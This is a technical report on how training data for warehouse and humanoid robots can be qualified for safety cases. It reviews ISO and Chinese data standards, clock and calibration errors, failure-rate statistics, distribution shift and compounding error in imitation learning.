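### Where the AI sits in the safety design

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, starts from the machine's design and distinguishes AI inside a safety function, AI-controlled equipment guarded by conventional safety functions, and AI used to develop safety functions. These three arrangements call for different evidence about data, and one robot can involve all of them. As a technical report, TR 5469 is informative and sets no requirements. Its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, would add requirements but is still a draft.

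A learned detector that stops the arm is AI inside a safety function, so the higher the risk, the more evidence the assessor needs about its training data. The technical report also sorts AI technologies into three groups: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods to make up for what the standards lack, and those for which no adequate methods are known. A camera-based person detector probably belongs in the second group, and careful control of its data would be one of the additional methods.

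When a conventional scanner guards an arm that a VLA controls, the VLA's training data still matters because it can affect how often the scanner has to act. Suppose the scanner misses one dangerous approach in 1,000, perhaps because a crouching person's shoulder is outside its beam. If the VLA moves the arm dangerously close to somebody once a month, the scanner will miss an approach about once in 83 years. If the VLA does so ten times a day for 250 working days a year, the same scanner will miss two or three of the 2,500 approaches each year. A safety case for this design therefore needs a limit on how often the VLA makes a dangerous approach, and tests after each retraining to show that the VLA stays within it.

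Mistakes made by AI used in development can carry over to the finished robot, even though that AI does not run on it. For example, a developer might use a model to label people in the training images for a person detector. If the model overlooks crouching people, the detector learns to treat them as background. If the developer also uses the same model to label the test images, the detector's output will match the labels and the test will not reveal this error. People therefore need to label at least part of the test set independently.

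### ISO's draft for humanoid robots

ISO 26264-1, *Humanoid robot datasets* (2026), is the most specific international project. Its scope consists of a framework for the life cycle of a dataset, general requirements for each stage from planning to decommissioning, and requirements for quality, security and privacy that apply throughout. It covers training, validation and test data, and applies to any organisation or individual that creates or manages such data for industrial, service or medical robots.

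The scope includes wheeled robots as well as two-legged ones, though it is doubtful whether a wheeled base with a single arm, like the warehouse robot, would count as a humanoid. Recordings made with handheld grippers are more likely to be covered, even though no robot was present, because the scope covers data used for models "applied in humanoid robots". How a dataset is used therefore seems to matter more than where it came from, so the scope would include much of the data used in the early stages of training.

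Planning is probably the most useful stage for a safety assessor. If the developer wrote down before recording that the dataset needed examples of workers crouching behind half-empty pallets, the assessor can compare the finished dataset with the plan. A description written afterwards tends to fit whatever the crew managed to record.

A developer may decommission a dataset because a camera was miscalibrated or a filmed worker withdrew consent, but robots already trained on the data keep what they learned. To be useful for safety, the decommissioning record would need to list every model trained on the dataset, so that someone could decide whether to retrain or recall each one.

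The project has moved quickly. MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, invited comments on the proposal until 3 December 2025. The proposal described existing datasets as often inconsistent and hard to combine, and listed better safety, more trust and less duplicated effort as expected benefits. *Humanoid robot datasets*, the project's entry at the German standards body DIN, gives a start date of 9 January 2026. ISO had a working draft by 1 April, and on 30 June it opened the ballot on a committee draft, the latest stage on record. The enquiry, approval and publication stages remain, and national bodies can still change the text. ISO projects usually take 18 to 36 months, which would put publication between mid-2027 and early 2029.

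ISO's robotics committee has a separate working group for datasets, WG 16. Other groups write the safety requirements for industrial mobile robots, self-balancing robots, and industrial and service robots generally. This division is sensible because people who know file formats may know little about stopping distances, but it leaves no single group clearly responsible for deciding what data a safety function needs.

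### The dataset passport

*Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes what some members of WG 16 think such a standard should contain. Xiugong Qin leads the ISO project, Xuan Wu convenes the working group, and two other authors sit on it. Their proposals are their own, however, and the text of the standard may differ.

Liu and colleagues argue that a robot recording, unlike most sentences or photographs, can't be understood by itself. Joint angles mean nothing without the robot they came from, and a force reading means little unless one knows what the hand was touching. They therefore treat the whole episode as the unit of data, and propose three sets of information to keep the robot's body, the scene, the task, the movement and the outcome together.

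An episode schema would describe the robot, scene, task, signals, movements, annotations and outcome in a common structure. For the warehouse robot, the record could show that a particular arm tried to move a carton in a dim aisle and stopped because somebody was crouching there. The outcome field would need a separate entry for protective stops. Otherwise, a developer who keeps only successful episodes would delete this one as a failure.

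The physical-coherence record would hold the robot's clocks, timestamp rules, synchronisation methods, calibration, units and geometry. A dataset is physically coherent if its separate signals can still be read as one physical event after people have processed and shared them. Liu and colleagues want later users to be able to check the original team's assumptions, and do not want to impose one synchronisation method or coordinate system.

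A life-cycle record would add the dataset's intended use, coverage, origin, processing history, annotation rules, test results, versions, access conditions, known limitations and eventual retirement. Together the three would form what Liu and colleagues call a "dataset passport". This is fairly close to the nuclear idea of data qualified for a stated use, since a passport would state the dataset's intended use and list its limitations. But in nuclear qualification, independent reviewers decide whether the data are good enough. Liu and colleagues include validation results in the passport but do not assign anyone outside the developer's organisation to check them.

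Their plan for the rest of the series could leave the crouching worker unrecorded. General requirements would apply to every dataset, and further parts would cover manipulation, locomotion, human-robot interaction and decision-making. The manipulation part would cover grasps, contact, tools and the state of objects, while body pose and proximity to people would fall under human-robot interaction. An episode in which a robot moves cartons while somebody crouches nearby belongs under both parts, even though the person is not interacting with the robot in the ordinary sense. If the developer classifies it only as manipulation, there may be no requirement to record that a person was there. Requiring an entry for bystanders in the general description of the scene could close this gap.

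The main argument for passports is that they make data easier to reuse. According to Liu and colleagues, robot data often sit in "assumption silos". One team knows which coordinate system its gripper uses but never writes it down, so another team cannot use the recordings. Wasting real data this way is expensive. In the paper's example from autonomous driving, an hour of real recordings costs about $180 and an hour of simulation about $2.20. The paper also reports that automation cut one step of building a dataset from 926 seconds to 26, which suggests that much of the extra documentation need not be done by hand. The paper does not test whether robots trained on well-documented data hurt fewer people.

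### What a clock error does to a distance

Physical coherence is the part of the proposal with the clearest connection to safety, because its errors have a size in centimetres. Liu and colleagues give the example of a person and a robot approaching each other at a combined speed of 2 metres per second. If the timing is uncertain by 100 milliseconds, the distance between them is uncertain by

Δd = v · Δt = 2 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.2 m

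where v is the closing speed and Δt the clock error. Suppose the camera's timestamps are 100 milliseconds late, so that an image taken at noon carries a time one tenth of a second after noon. When a reviewer matches the image to the arm's position at that later time, the person appears about 20 centimetres too far away. A true gap of 0.9 metres becomes an apparent gap of 1.1 metres, and a reviewer who is checking whether the robot kept one metre away records a pass. With an error in the other direction, the reviewer would record false alarms.

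Whether the timestamps are early or late also matters for training. If they are 100 milliseconds early, each movement is paired with a slightly later image. The operator may have begun to stop the arm when the person was 1.2 metres away, but the paired image shows the person at one metre. A VLA that imitates these episodes learns to stop 20 centimetres too late. Late timestamps would teach it to stop too early, which is annoying but safer. Timestamp errors make little difference to a detector that only marks people in single images, because its labels don't depend on when the image was taken.

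In the warehouse, a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second and an arm moving towards them at 1 metre per second close at 2.6 metres per second, so the same clock error becomes a position error of 26 centimetres. The safety layer in the earlier calculation had a margin of only 11 centimetres. If the assessor allows 5 centimetres for timing errors in the recordings, the streams must agree to within 0.05 / 2.6 seconds, or about 19 milliseconds. Even with perfect clocks, a camera that takes 30 frames per second can use almost 17 milliseconds of this allowance, because the nearest frame can be that far from the moment of interest. Synchronising the clocks is easier. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a standard network protocol kept variation to around 100 microseconds, or about a quarter of a millimetre at this speed.

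Some timing errors have larger effects than this simple multiplication suggests, because software uses the signals to calculate other quantities. In one result that Liu and colleagues cite, a 40-millisecond offset between a camera and a motion sensor led to errors of up to 10 metres in a machine's estimate of its own position. In another, an offset of 849 milliseconds between two machines led to an estimate of 2.34 metres per second for a speed that was actually 6.30. These examples come from mobile robots and vehicles. Liu and colleagues offer them as reference points and do not propose limits for humanoids.

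Spatial errors work in much the same way. If a camera's recorded angle is wrong by one degree, a person three metres away appears about 5 centimetres to one side of their true position. That would use up the same allowance as the 19 milliseconds.

### China's standard system and its first data standards

China has gone further than ISO in publishing documents about robot data. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up a standards committee for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence in December 2025. On 28 February 2026 the committee released a "standard system", a six-part map of the standards it wants. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports that more than 120 research institutions, companies and other bodies helped develop it.

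Data fall under the part on "brain-like and intelligent computing". According to SESEC, which monitors Chinese standards for European standards bodies, this part includes managing data throughout their life cycle and training models. The committee also named 52 standards it wants urgently, in areas including safety protocols and data benchmarks. All the companies on the committee are Chinese-owned, and SESEC expects some rivalry with the national AI standards committee, which also works on embodied intelligence.

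Yin Chengxin of the committee's secretariat told 杨 (2026), a reporter for China Electronics News, that the safety standards should cover development, training, deployment, operation, maintenance and retirement, so that risks can be identified and responsibility traced. Including training is a good sign, but this is a stated aim with little detail about what evidence a developer would have to produce.

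The ministry then drafted a wider national guide, open for comment from 25 August to 23 September 2026. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028. The 第一财经 editorial *完善标准体系，引领人形机器人产业行稳致远* (2026) adds that the draft provides for data-sharing agreements and a system for certifying compatibility. A compatibility certificate might assure a buyer that the files will work with other equipment, but it would not show whether the episodes are suitable for teaching a robot to stop.

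Some Chinese standards are already in force. GB/Z 218.1-2026, which covers the quality of real data for embodied AI, took effect on publication, according to 章 and 戚 (2026) in *标准赋能向新而行具身智能领域国家标准发布*, an announcement from an institute that helped draft the standard. The "Z" marks it as a guidance document, so it is not mandatory. *具身智能有了国家标准* (2026), a 中金在线 article that promotes Huawei Cloud, one of the standard's lead drafters, describes it as covering accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness, and methods for evaluating them.

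A companion document, GB/Z 220-2026, sets requirements for platforms that generate data. According to the Huawei article, developers who follow this document could collect 20% of their training samples and generate the other 80%. A quality standard for real data would then apply to only a fifth of the samples.

The industry standard SJ/T 12250-2026 covers data collection, and another, YD/T 6771-2026, covers quality requirements for embodied-AI datasets and ways to evaluate them. The second took effect on 1 November 2026. Nine days later, China's national committee on data standards formed a working group on embodied data, as DoNews' *从“采得多”到“用得上”* reports. The column links the working group to the market for data, where an hour of recordings from a real robot sells for about 300 to 1,000 yuan and buyers have had no common way to tell whether one hour is worth more than another. It quotes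 Yao Maoqing, co-founder of the robot maker AgiBot, as saying that hours measure production capacity, not quality.

These documents count against any claim that robot data have no published quality standard. According to their public descriptions, they support trade, sharing and model evaluation, but none of the descriptions links a level of data quality to a safety function. Data would need that link to be "qualified" in a safety case.

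### What an assessor could measure

Some requirements in these standards produce a number that an assessor can check without trusting the developer. Others produce a document, and the assessor can confirm that it exists, is consistent and is followed by people in the organisation, but often can't confirm that it is true. Most topics include both kinds of requirement.

| Topic | What an assessor could measure | What depends on documents |
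|---|---|---|
| Clocks and calibration | Delay between an arm's recorded motion and its motion in the video; position error on a known target | How the crew set up the equipment on each day |
| Completeness | Missing frames, readings and timestamps | Why they are missing |
| Labels | Agreement with new, independent labels on a sample | The instructions and training that labellers received |
| Coverage | Number of episodes for each listed condition | Why the list contains those conditions and no others |
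| Independence of test data | Near-identical images; people, places or days that appear in both sets | Whether developers repeatedly adjusted the model after seeing test results |
| Filtering | Difference between raw and released data, if the raw data still exist | The reasons for each filter |
| Origin and rights | Whether files have changed since somebody signed a record of them | Who collected the data and whether the people filmed agreed |
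| Decommissioning | Whether the dataset is gone from the systems the assessor can inspect | Whether other copies exist and which models learned from the data |

A requirement can be measurable and still fail to address the hazard. A Beijing government list of datasets that organisations want, 北京市经济和信息化局's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), includes a request for robot data with 99% annotation accuracy. An assessor can test that by relabelling a sample. But overall accuracy, like average training error, hides rare cases. A large dataset could reach 99% even if every label for a crouching person were wrong. The assessor would have to measure accuracy separately for each condition that matters to the safety function.

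The same request requires suppliers to mask faces and other private areas in the images. This is also easy to check, and it protects the people in the recordings. But masking might harm the detector, which could learn to associate blurred patches with people and then miss workers whose faces are not blurred. Meeting the privacy requirement does not ensure that the safety requirement is met, so somebody has to test the detector on unmasked people before relying on it.

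Keeping the raw data would let an assessor check much more, but it is expensive. Liu and colleagues mention a teleoperation setup that produces about 185 megabytes per second. At that rate, 10,000 hours of recordings would fill about 6.7 petabytes. Developers therefore have a strong reason to compress or delete data, but an assessor can't measure what has been deleted and has to rely on documentation instead. A reasonable compromise might be to keep all the raw data for episodes with people nearby and a random sample of the rest, which requires a record of which episodes had people nearby.

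Setting thresholds is the larger difficulty. For timing, an assessor can derive a threshold from the safety function, as with the 19 milliseconds above, because speed and distance determine how much error is tolerable. No comparable method uses a stopping distance to calculate how many examples of crouching workers a dataset needs. ISO/IEC 5259 provides ways to count these examples, and a passport would record the number, but whether 50 or 5,000 are enough depends on how the detector generalises from them and how often it is allowed to fail.

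## What statistics can and cannot prove from robot data

Statisticians can calculate how many crouching workers a detector must recognise in a test before an assessor can put a limit on how often it misses one, but there is no formula for how many it needs in its training data. Training data shape a model's behaviour, so five thousand training examples of crouching workers are a good reason to expect a capable detector. The assessor still needs independent test data to support a claim about how often it fails.

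A test is good evidence of a model's failure rate only if its results had no influence on the model. The training and test sets must therefore have different workers, days and sites, and the developer must not use test results to choose between models. If 20 versions of a detector each miss 15% of crouching workers, there is about a 55% chance that at least one version will complete 20 test runs without a miss. Twenty runs without a miss normally support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most about 14%. A developer who reports only the lucky version would therefore claim a limit below the true rate more than half the time.

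*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a test protocol that guards against this kind of selection. Testers write the success criteria before the run and alternate between competing models within one session. Someone else scores the results without knowing which model produced them. The protocol comes with a warning of "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

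### The rule of three

Suppose a frozen detector misses a crouching worker with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Engineers call the result the rule of three. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the exact limits as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

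The 95% means that if the true miss rate were above the limit, a run of that length with no misses would happen less than one time in 20. A single miss raises the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. If the developer retrains the detector after a miss, it is strictly speaking a new detector, and the count starts again from zero.

For a function that works continuously, the evidence is counted in hours instead of trials. Showing that a dangerous failure happens at most once per million hours takes about 3 million hours without one. A pilot of 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which is nine months for one robot working 4,000 hours a year, is only enough to show a rate of at most about one per 1,000 hours.

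*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calculates the hours that match the failure rates in IEC 61508. The table adds the corresponding performance levels and the time a fleet of 100 such robots would need.

| Dangerous failures per hour, upper limit | Level | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Time for 100 robots, at 95% |
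|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1, PL b | 300,000 | 460,000 | 9 months |
| 1 in 1 million | SIL 2, PL d | 3 million | 4.6 million | 7.5 years |
| 1 in 10 million | SIL 3, PL e | 30 million | 46 million | 75 years |
| 1 in 100 million | SIL 4, no PL | 300 million | 460 million | 750 years |

The level for the warehouse robot comes from a chart that IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains in its guide to ISO 13849-1. The designer judges how bad an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. A blow from the arm could cause permanent injury, and workers probably come near it more often than once every 15 minutes. The level is therefore PL d if a person can usually avoid the arm, and PL e if they scarcely can, as when a worker is crouching behind a pallet. The designer may go one level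 lower if accidents on comparable machines are rare and mild, but a new kind of robot has few comparable machines to judge by.

Staged tests can shorten the wait, because most warehouse hours include no crouching worker and so don't test whether the robot detects one. If somebody crouches near the arm once per 1,000 hours, a detector that misses one such person in 1,000 fails about once per million hours. Three thousand staged approaches without a miss would support that miss rate, and a team could run them in a few weeks. But if people crouch near the arm ten times an hour, supporting the same hourly failure rate requires 30 million staged approaches without a miss. The argument therefore depends on a count of how often people crouch near the arm at the site, and *Physical AI* includes such exposure counts among the requirements for any claim about rare events. The staged approaches also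 have to resemble real ones, and a mannequin in a clean jacket may not look enough like a real worker.

### What SIL and PL failure rates leave out

A supplier can obtain a certificate for PL d without testing anything for 3 million hours. The failure rates in these scales cover random hardware failures, such as a worn relay or a broken wire. Manufacturers have data on how often such parts fail, so the designer can calculate the rate for the whole function. In IFA's example of a guard door that stops a machine, the designer adds the rates for the door switch, the logic and the drives. ISO published a technical report in 2026 with a more precise method of calculation, based on Markov models, which track a system as it moves between working and failed states.

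For the warehouse detector, the designer might add 2 dangerous failures per 10 million hours for the camera, 3 for the processor and 1 for the brake circuit. The total of 6 per 10 million hours is within PL d, but it includes only hardware failures, so it would be the same if the network had never seen a crouching person in training.

A missing posture in the training data counts as a systematic failure. The mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems* quotes the IEC 61508 definition, under which systematic failures "by their very nature, cannot be accurately predicted". *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020) explains that the standard, by design, assigns them no probability. It uses a non-numerical grade, "systematic capability", for how suitable a component is for a safety function at a given SIL.

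IEC 61508 recommends development methods for conventional software at each safety integrity level. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the safety function has a required failure rate but nobody has to demonstrate that the software in it meets one. They argue that the software inherits the function's requirement, and they know of very few cases in which a developer has shown an assessor that it was met.

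The gap is wider for learned software, because design rules and code reviews reveal little about a trained network. The closest equivalent would be requirements on how developers specify, collect and check its training data. Qualified data would give a reason to believe that systematic faults are few, but would not supply the missing failure rate.

A frozen network always produces the same output for the same image, so the randomness in its failures comes from what appears in front of the camera. If the network fails on a certain set of images, its failure rate is the share of images in the warehouse that belong to that set. The rate therefore depends on both the network and the warehouse.

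Ladkin and Littlewood conclude from this that past operating hours support a reliability figure for future use only if the future inputs have an "identical" distribution to the past ones, not just a similar one. They consider a customer who has logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it in a SIL 3 function. That is more than enough hours, but each run from start-up to shut-down contains a long sequence of inputs that will probably never recur, and they see no practical way to show that inputs in the new use will have the same distribution.

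They also require every failure to be detected, which is hard with robots. If the detector overlooks a crouching worker but the arm swings the other way, the log records an ordinary hour. If the log catches only half of all misses, a clean record supports a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n. The team needs a second source, such as overhead camera footage that a person reviews, to find the misses that did no harm.

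A system with a good record can also fail because of a hidden dependency. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had tried to avoid relying on satellite positioning and assured the assessors that it didn't. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A detector might similarly depend on the orange vests that everyone wore during testing.

### Why episodes count for less than their number

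The rule of three applies only to independent trials. Twenty runs in one morning share the lighting, the camera calibration, the operator and often the same pallet, so if one run succeeds, the next probably will too. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how many independent trials would provide the same amount of evidence.

Suppose each scene contributes m episodes, each outcome has variance v, and any two outcomes from the same scene have correlation r. The total for one scene then has variance

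m·v + m·(m − 1)·r·v = m·v·(1 + (m − 1)·r)

Independent episodes would give only m·v. Correlation therefore inflates the variance by the factor in brackets, and n episodes are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

independent ones. The public robot dataset DROID has 76,000 episodes from 564 scenes, according to Liu and colleagues, or about 135 per scene. With an assumed r of 0.1, it counts as about 5,300 independent episodes. AgiBot World, with just over a million episodes from 106 scenes, counts as only about 1,060. At this correlation, no scene can contribute more than the equivalent of ten independent episodes, however long a crew records there.

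Nobody has measured r for these datasets as a whole, and it varies by question. It might be close to 1 for whether the camera works in a room's light and close to 0 for whether a grasp slips. The effective number describes how precisely the data can estimate an average, such as a success rate, rather than how much a model learns from them. Dependence also limits learning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that longer episodes contain more steps but do not in general reduce the learning error, because the steps within an episode depend on one another.

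The correction can be large for safety tests. Yang and colleagues take 300 runs without an incident, which would support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate if the runs were independent. If the runs came from 15 sessions of 20, a within-session correlation r of 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 103 independent runs and raise the limit to roughly 2.9%. If r were 1, they would count as only 15 runs, and the limit would be 18%.

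A team can estimate r from the differences between sessions, unless every run succeeded and there are no differences to measure. In that case, the team could estimate r from a graded measurement, such as the distance at which the arm stopped, and assume that misses are correlated to a similar degree. Otherwise, a cautious assessor would count sessions instead of runs. Spreading the same 300 runs over 100 days costs more but gives a far stronger result.

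Simulation avoids part of the problem. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing learned controllers, uses an exact version of the limit that also works when some trials fail. It resets the simulator to a new random state before each episode so that nothing carries over from the previous one. But even independent episodes share the simulator's errors, and running more of them does not average those errors out.

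Comparisons between models also need large samples. Yang and colleagues calculate that telling a 70% success rate from a 60% one takes about 354 independent trials of each model, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the same formula, a developer who adds data on crouching workers would need about 23,500 trials of each version of the model to show that the miss rate fell from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

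*Physical AI* cites a method that cut the number of trials by up to 32% by checking results as they arrive and stopping early. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, pairing real trials with simulated ones reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the two agree closely, but not at all when they are unrelated. Reductions of this size help with a comparison that needs hundreds of trials, but they hardly matter when the shortfall is a factor of a thousand.

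### When conditions change

Even a perfect test result describes only the conditions of the test. A limit on what can happen elsewhere comes from the total variation distance, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. If P is the distribution of situations in the test and Q is the distribution in the new warehouse, the distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no situation in common. For any loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a missed worker and 0 otherwise,

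expected loss under Q ≤ expected loss under P + TV(P, Q)

The difference between the two expected losses is the sum, over all situations x, of (Q(x) − P(x)) times the loss at x. In the worst case, the loss is 1 in every situation that has become more common and 0 in all others, so the sum equals the total variation distance.

Suppose people crouch in 0.1% of the test scenes but in 2% of the scenes at a new site, where workers restock low shelves, and the scenes are otherwise alike. The distance between the two sets of scenes is 0.019. If the detector missed 0.015% of all people in the test, it could miss up to about 1.9% at the new site, assuming it fails on every additional crouching worker. An assessor who knows the miss rate for each posture can make a much more precise estimate. If the detector misses 0.01% of standing people and 5% of crouching people, its overall miss rate rises from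 0.015% to 0.11%. The miss rate for each condition is therefore far more useful than the average, provided that the list of conditions includes the ones that change.

The general bound rarely helps at the levels functional safety requires. It guarantees that the failure probability rises by less than one in a million only if the total variation distance is also below one in a million. Two consecutive weeks in the same warehouse probably differ by more than that.

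The distance is also extremely hard to estimate for images. A small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of more than 900,000 numbers, and no exact image is ever likely to appear twice. Counting matches between two sets of photographs from the same aisle would therefore find none, giving an estimated distance of 1 although the true distance is 0.

A developer can instead train a classifier to guess which of two warehouses an image came from. If it sorts 75% of the images correctly, with equal numbers from each site, the distance between the two sets of images is at least 0.5. This is a lower limit, but a safety case needs an upper limit. If the classifier can't tell the sites apart, they may be alike or the classifier may be poor. A high score doesn't show that people are harder to detect at one site, since a new wall colour can push the distance to 1 without affecting detection.

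The developer then has to argue which differences matter, and knowledge of physics helps. For example, engineers understand how dim light reduces contrast and can test the effect in steps, whereas the colour of a wall twenty metres behind the worker is unlikely to affect detection. Such an argument can be convincing, but it is not a statistical result.

### How small errors grow during a task

A person detector's outputs usually do not affect the images used to test it, but each movement a VLA makes changes what its cameras record next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this breaks the usual assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution. A policy that moves the arm slightly off the demonstrated path reaches situations that the operator never recorded, where its next error may be larger.

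Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the worst case. Let ε be the average chance of a wrong action per step in the situations that the expert encounters, let the task have T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The chance of at least one mistake is no more than T·ε. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from it and pays the full cost of up to T steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

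T · (T·ε) = T²·ε

At three new plans per second, a one-minute task has 180 steps. If one action in 10,000 is wrong and mistakes have no after-effects, the expected number of mistakes is 0.018. With after-effects, the worst-case bound is 3.2 steps' worth of cost, or 13 for a two-minute task. Researchers have constructed tasks in which costs grow this way, so the bound is tight, but it doesn't predict what an ordinary robot will do.

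If the expert could repair any single mistake at a cost of at most u, the bound becomes u·T·ε, so costs grow only in proportion to T. To use this, Ross and colleagues let the learner act, asked the expert for the right action in each situation it reached, added the answers to the dataset and retrained. This teaches the policy how to recover from its mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) adds that asking the expert brings no improvement in the worst case, where recovery may be impossible. Recovery is a fair assumption when the arm has gripped a carton badly, but no later movement can repair a blow to a worker's head, so the more favourable bound helps least with the errors that matter most in a safety case.

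Foster and colleagues weakened the classic result in another way. They showed that when a network is trained with logarithmic loss, its error need not grow with task length. This holds if the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range, the same network acts at every step, and some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. If each step can add its own penalty, the error grows linearly with task length. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with these results.

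*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) argues that such guarantees do not carry over to deterministic policies with continuous actions. The guarantees require the policy's actions to be close to the expert's in total variation or a similar measure. If the expert turns a joint by 10 degrees and the policy turns it by 10.001, an engineer would call the match excellent, but the total variation distance is 1, the maximum.

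Their own result is worse than the quadratic bound. In some systems where disturbances die out by themselves, the errors of any smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from expert episodes grow exponentially with task length. For example, an error of 0.1 millimetres that grew by 5% per step would reach about 65 centimetres after 180 steps. If the physical system is itself unstable, as a balancing robot is, in some cases no method that learns only from expert episodes can avoid exponential growth.

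Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behavioural cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the expert's episodes are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to obtain such data. The recording team adds small random disturbances to the expert's movements, so that the episodes include the expert's corrections and the team doesn't have to question the expert repeatedly. This is one of the few cases in which a theorem connects a property of training data to the behaviour of the finished policy, and an assessor could check the recordings for that property. But the disturbances only vary the position of the arm slightly, so they don't add new situations to the data, such as a worker crouching in the aisle.

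Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the system is stable without feedback, executing sufficiently long action chunks before taking a new observation prevents exponential growth in error. They argue that robot arms often meet this condition because fast low-level controllers hold the commanded position. The drawback of long chunks near people is that the VLA does not react to a worker who appears while a chunk is running.

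*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested the condition on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. The study added a small error to one movement and measured whether the resulting deviation at least doubled or halved over the next 24 steps. Depending on the task, the deviation clearly grew in 3% to 31% of states and clearly shrank in at most 5.5%. Most states showed no clear change. Over only 8 steps, the deviation grew in 40% to 85% of states, because deviations tended to rise quickly and then level off. Replanning after every step often stopped the growth but rarely reversed it.

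It is reassuring that errors in these tasks levelled off rather than continuing to grow exponentially. But the stability the guarantee requires was uncommon, and the study followed only one error at a time. A low error on held-out episodes is therefore weak evidence of how the robot will perform over a complete task. The developer also has to run the finished robot from start to finish and record how close it comes to people.

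### Which claims data can support alone

Data alone can support claims about moderate failure rates under conditions that the tests reproduce. If a detector misses no crouching workers in 3,000 independent staged approaches, a team can state with 95% confidence that this version misses fewer than one in 1,000 in these aisles, with this lighting and this camera. Yang and colleagues sensibly propose releasing a model only if the upper confidence limit on safety violations, which the team defines separately from task failures, is within the accepted risk. They would also report the result for the weakest condition next to the overall figure.

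A claim of one failure in millions of hours needs support from the system's design as well as from testing. Suppose a VLA runs for 3,000 independent hours without moving the arm dangerously close to a person, and a separate safety layer catches all of 3,000 staged approaches. The first test shows with 95% confidence that the VLA makes at most one dangerous approach per 1,000 hours, and the second shows with 95% confidence that the safety layer misses at most one in 1,000. Multiplying these limits gives at most one unprotected approach per million hours, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. Two feasible tests can therefore replace the 3 million hours of testing otherwise needed to reach the same figure.

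The multiplication is valid only if the layer's miss rate applies to the approaches that the VLA causes. A crouching worker in poor light may be hard for both systems to detect, in which case both fail together. The team should therefore stage the approaches in situations where the VLA has failed, and use a different type of sensor for the layer where possible. Limits on speed and force also help because they reduce the harm from a miss, so the safety case does not have to prove as low a failure rate.

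Applying results from one site to another requires an argument about which differences matter, followed by tests at the new site. Monitoring can then show whether conditions there stay the same. Yang and colleagues describe an alarm that the developer calibrates on examples from normal operation, so that at most, say, 1% of new images trigger it if conditions are unchanged. This limits false alarms but not missed workers, and the guarantee weakens when successive images are similar or conditions drift, both of which happen in a warehouse.

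Operating the robots also adds evidence. One hundred robots working 4,000 hours a year would collect 400,000 hours in the first year. That is enough to support an upper limit of about one dangerous failure per 130,000 hours, if none occurred, every failure was detectable and the hours were independent. The operator would have to keep the model and the conditions essentially unchanged for that year, but operators usually want to retrain on new episodes. Workers in the aisles would be exposed to the robots before the evidence was complete, so the safety layer has to be adequate from the first day.

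## Turning hazards into data requirements

A test can only cover the conditions somebody has listed, and for a safety case that list has to come from the hazards. Safety engineers go from hazard to test in six steps. They name a hazard, write a safety requirement that controls it, describe the operating domain, identify the conditions that could make the requirement fail, decide how many examples they need and how accurate these must be, and set an acceptance test. University researchers, the car industry and an aviation regulator have each developed a version of this process. All the versions suit a component with one fixed job, such as a person detector, much better than a robot that takes spoken instructions.

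### From a missed stop sign to a set of photographs

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on the part of a self-driving car that recognises stop signs.

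The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed. A careful human driver is the benchmark for how many misses per 1,000 miles are acceptable, and dividing that number by the number of stop signs along those miles gives a limit per sign. Each sign appears in many video frames and the car needs room to brake, so the detector must find any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. It must also keep the chance of a false detection below 1% per frame and the position error below 1.2 metres.

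The developers then translate these requirements into a measure they can apply to a model. In the example, the measure is mean average precision, a combined score for finding, naming and locating objects. The model has to score at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

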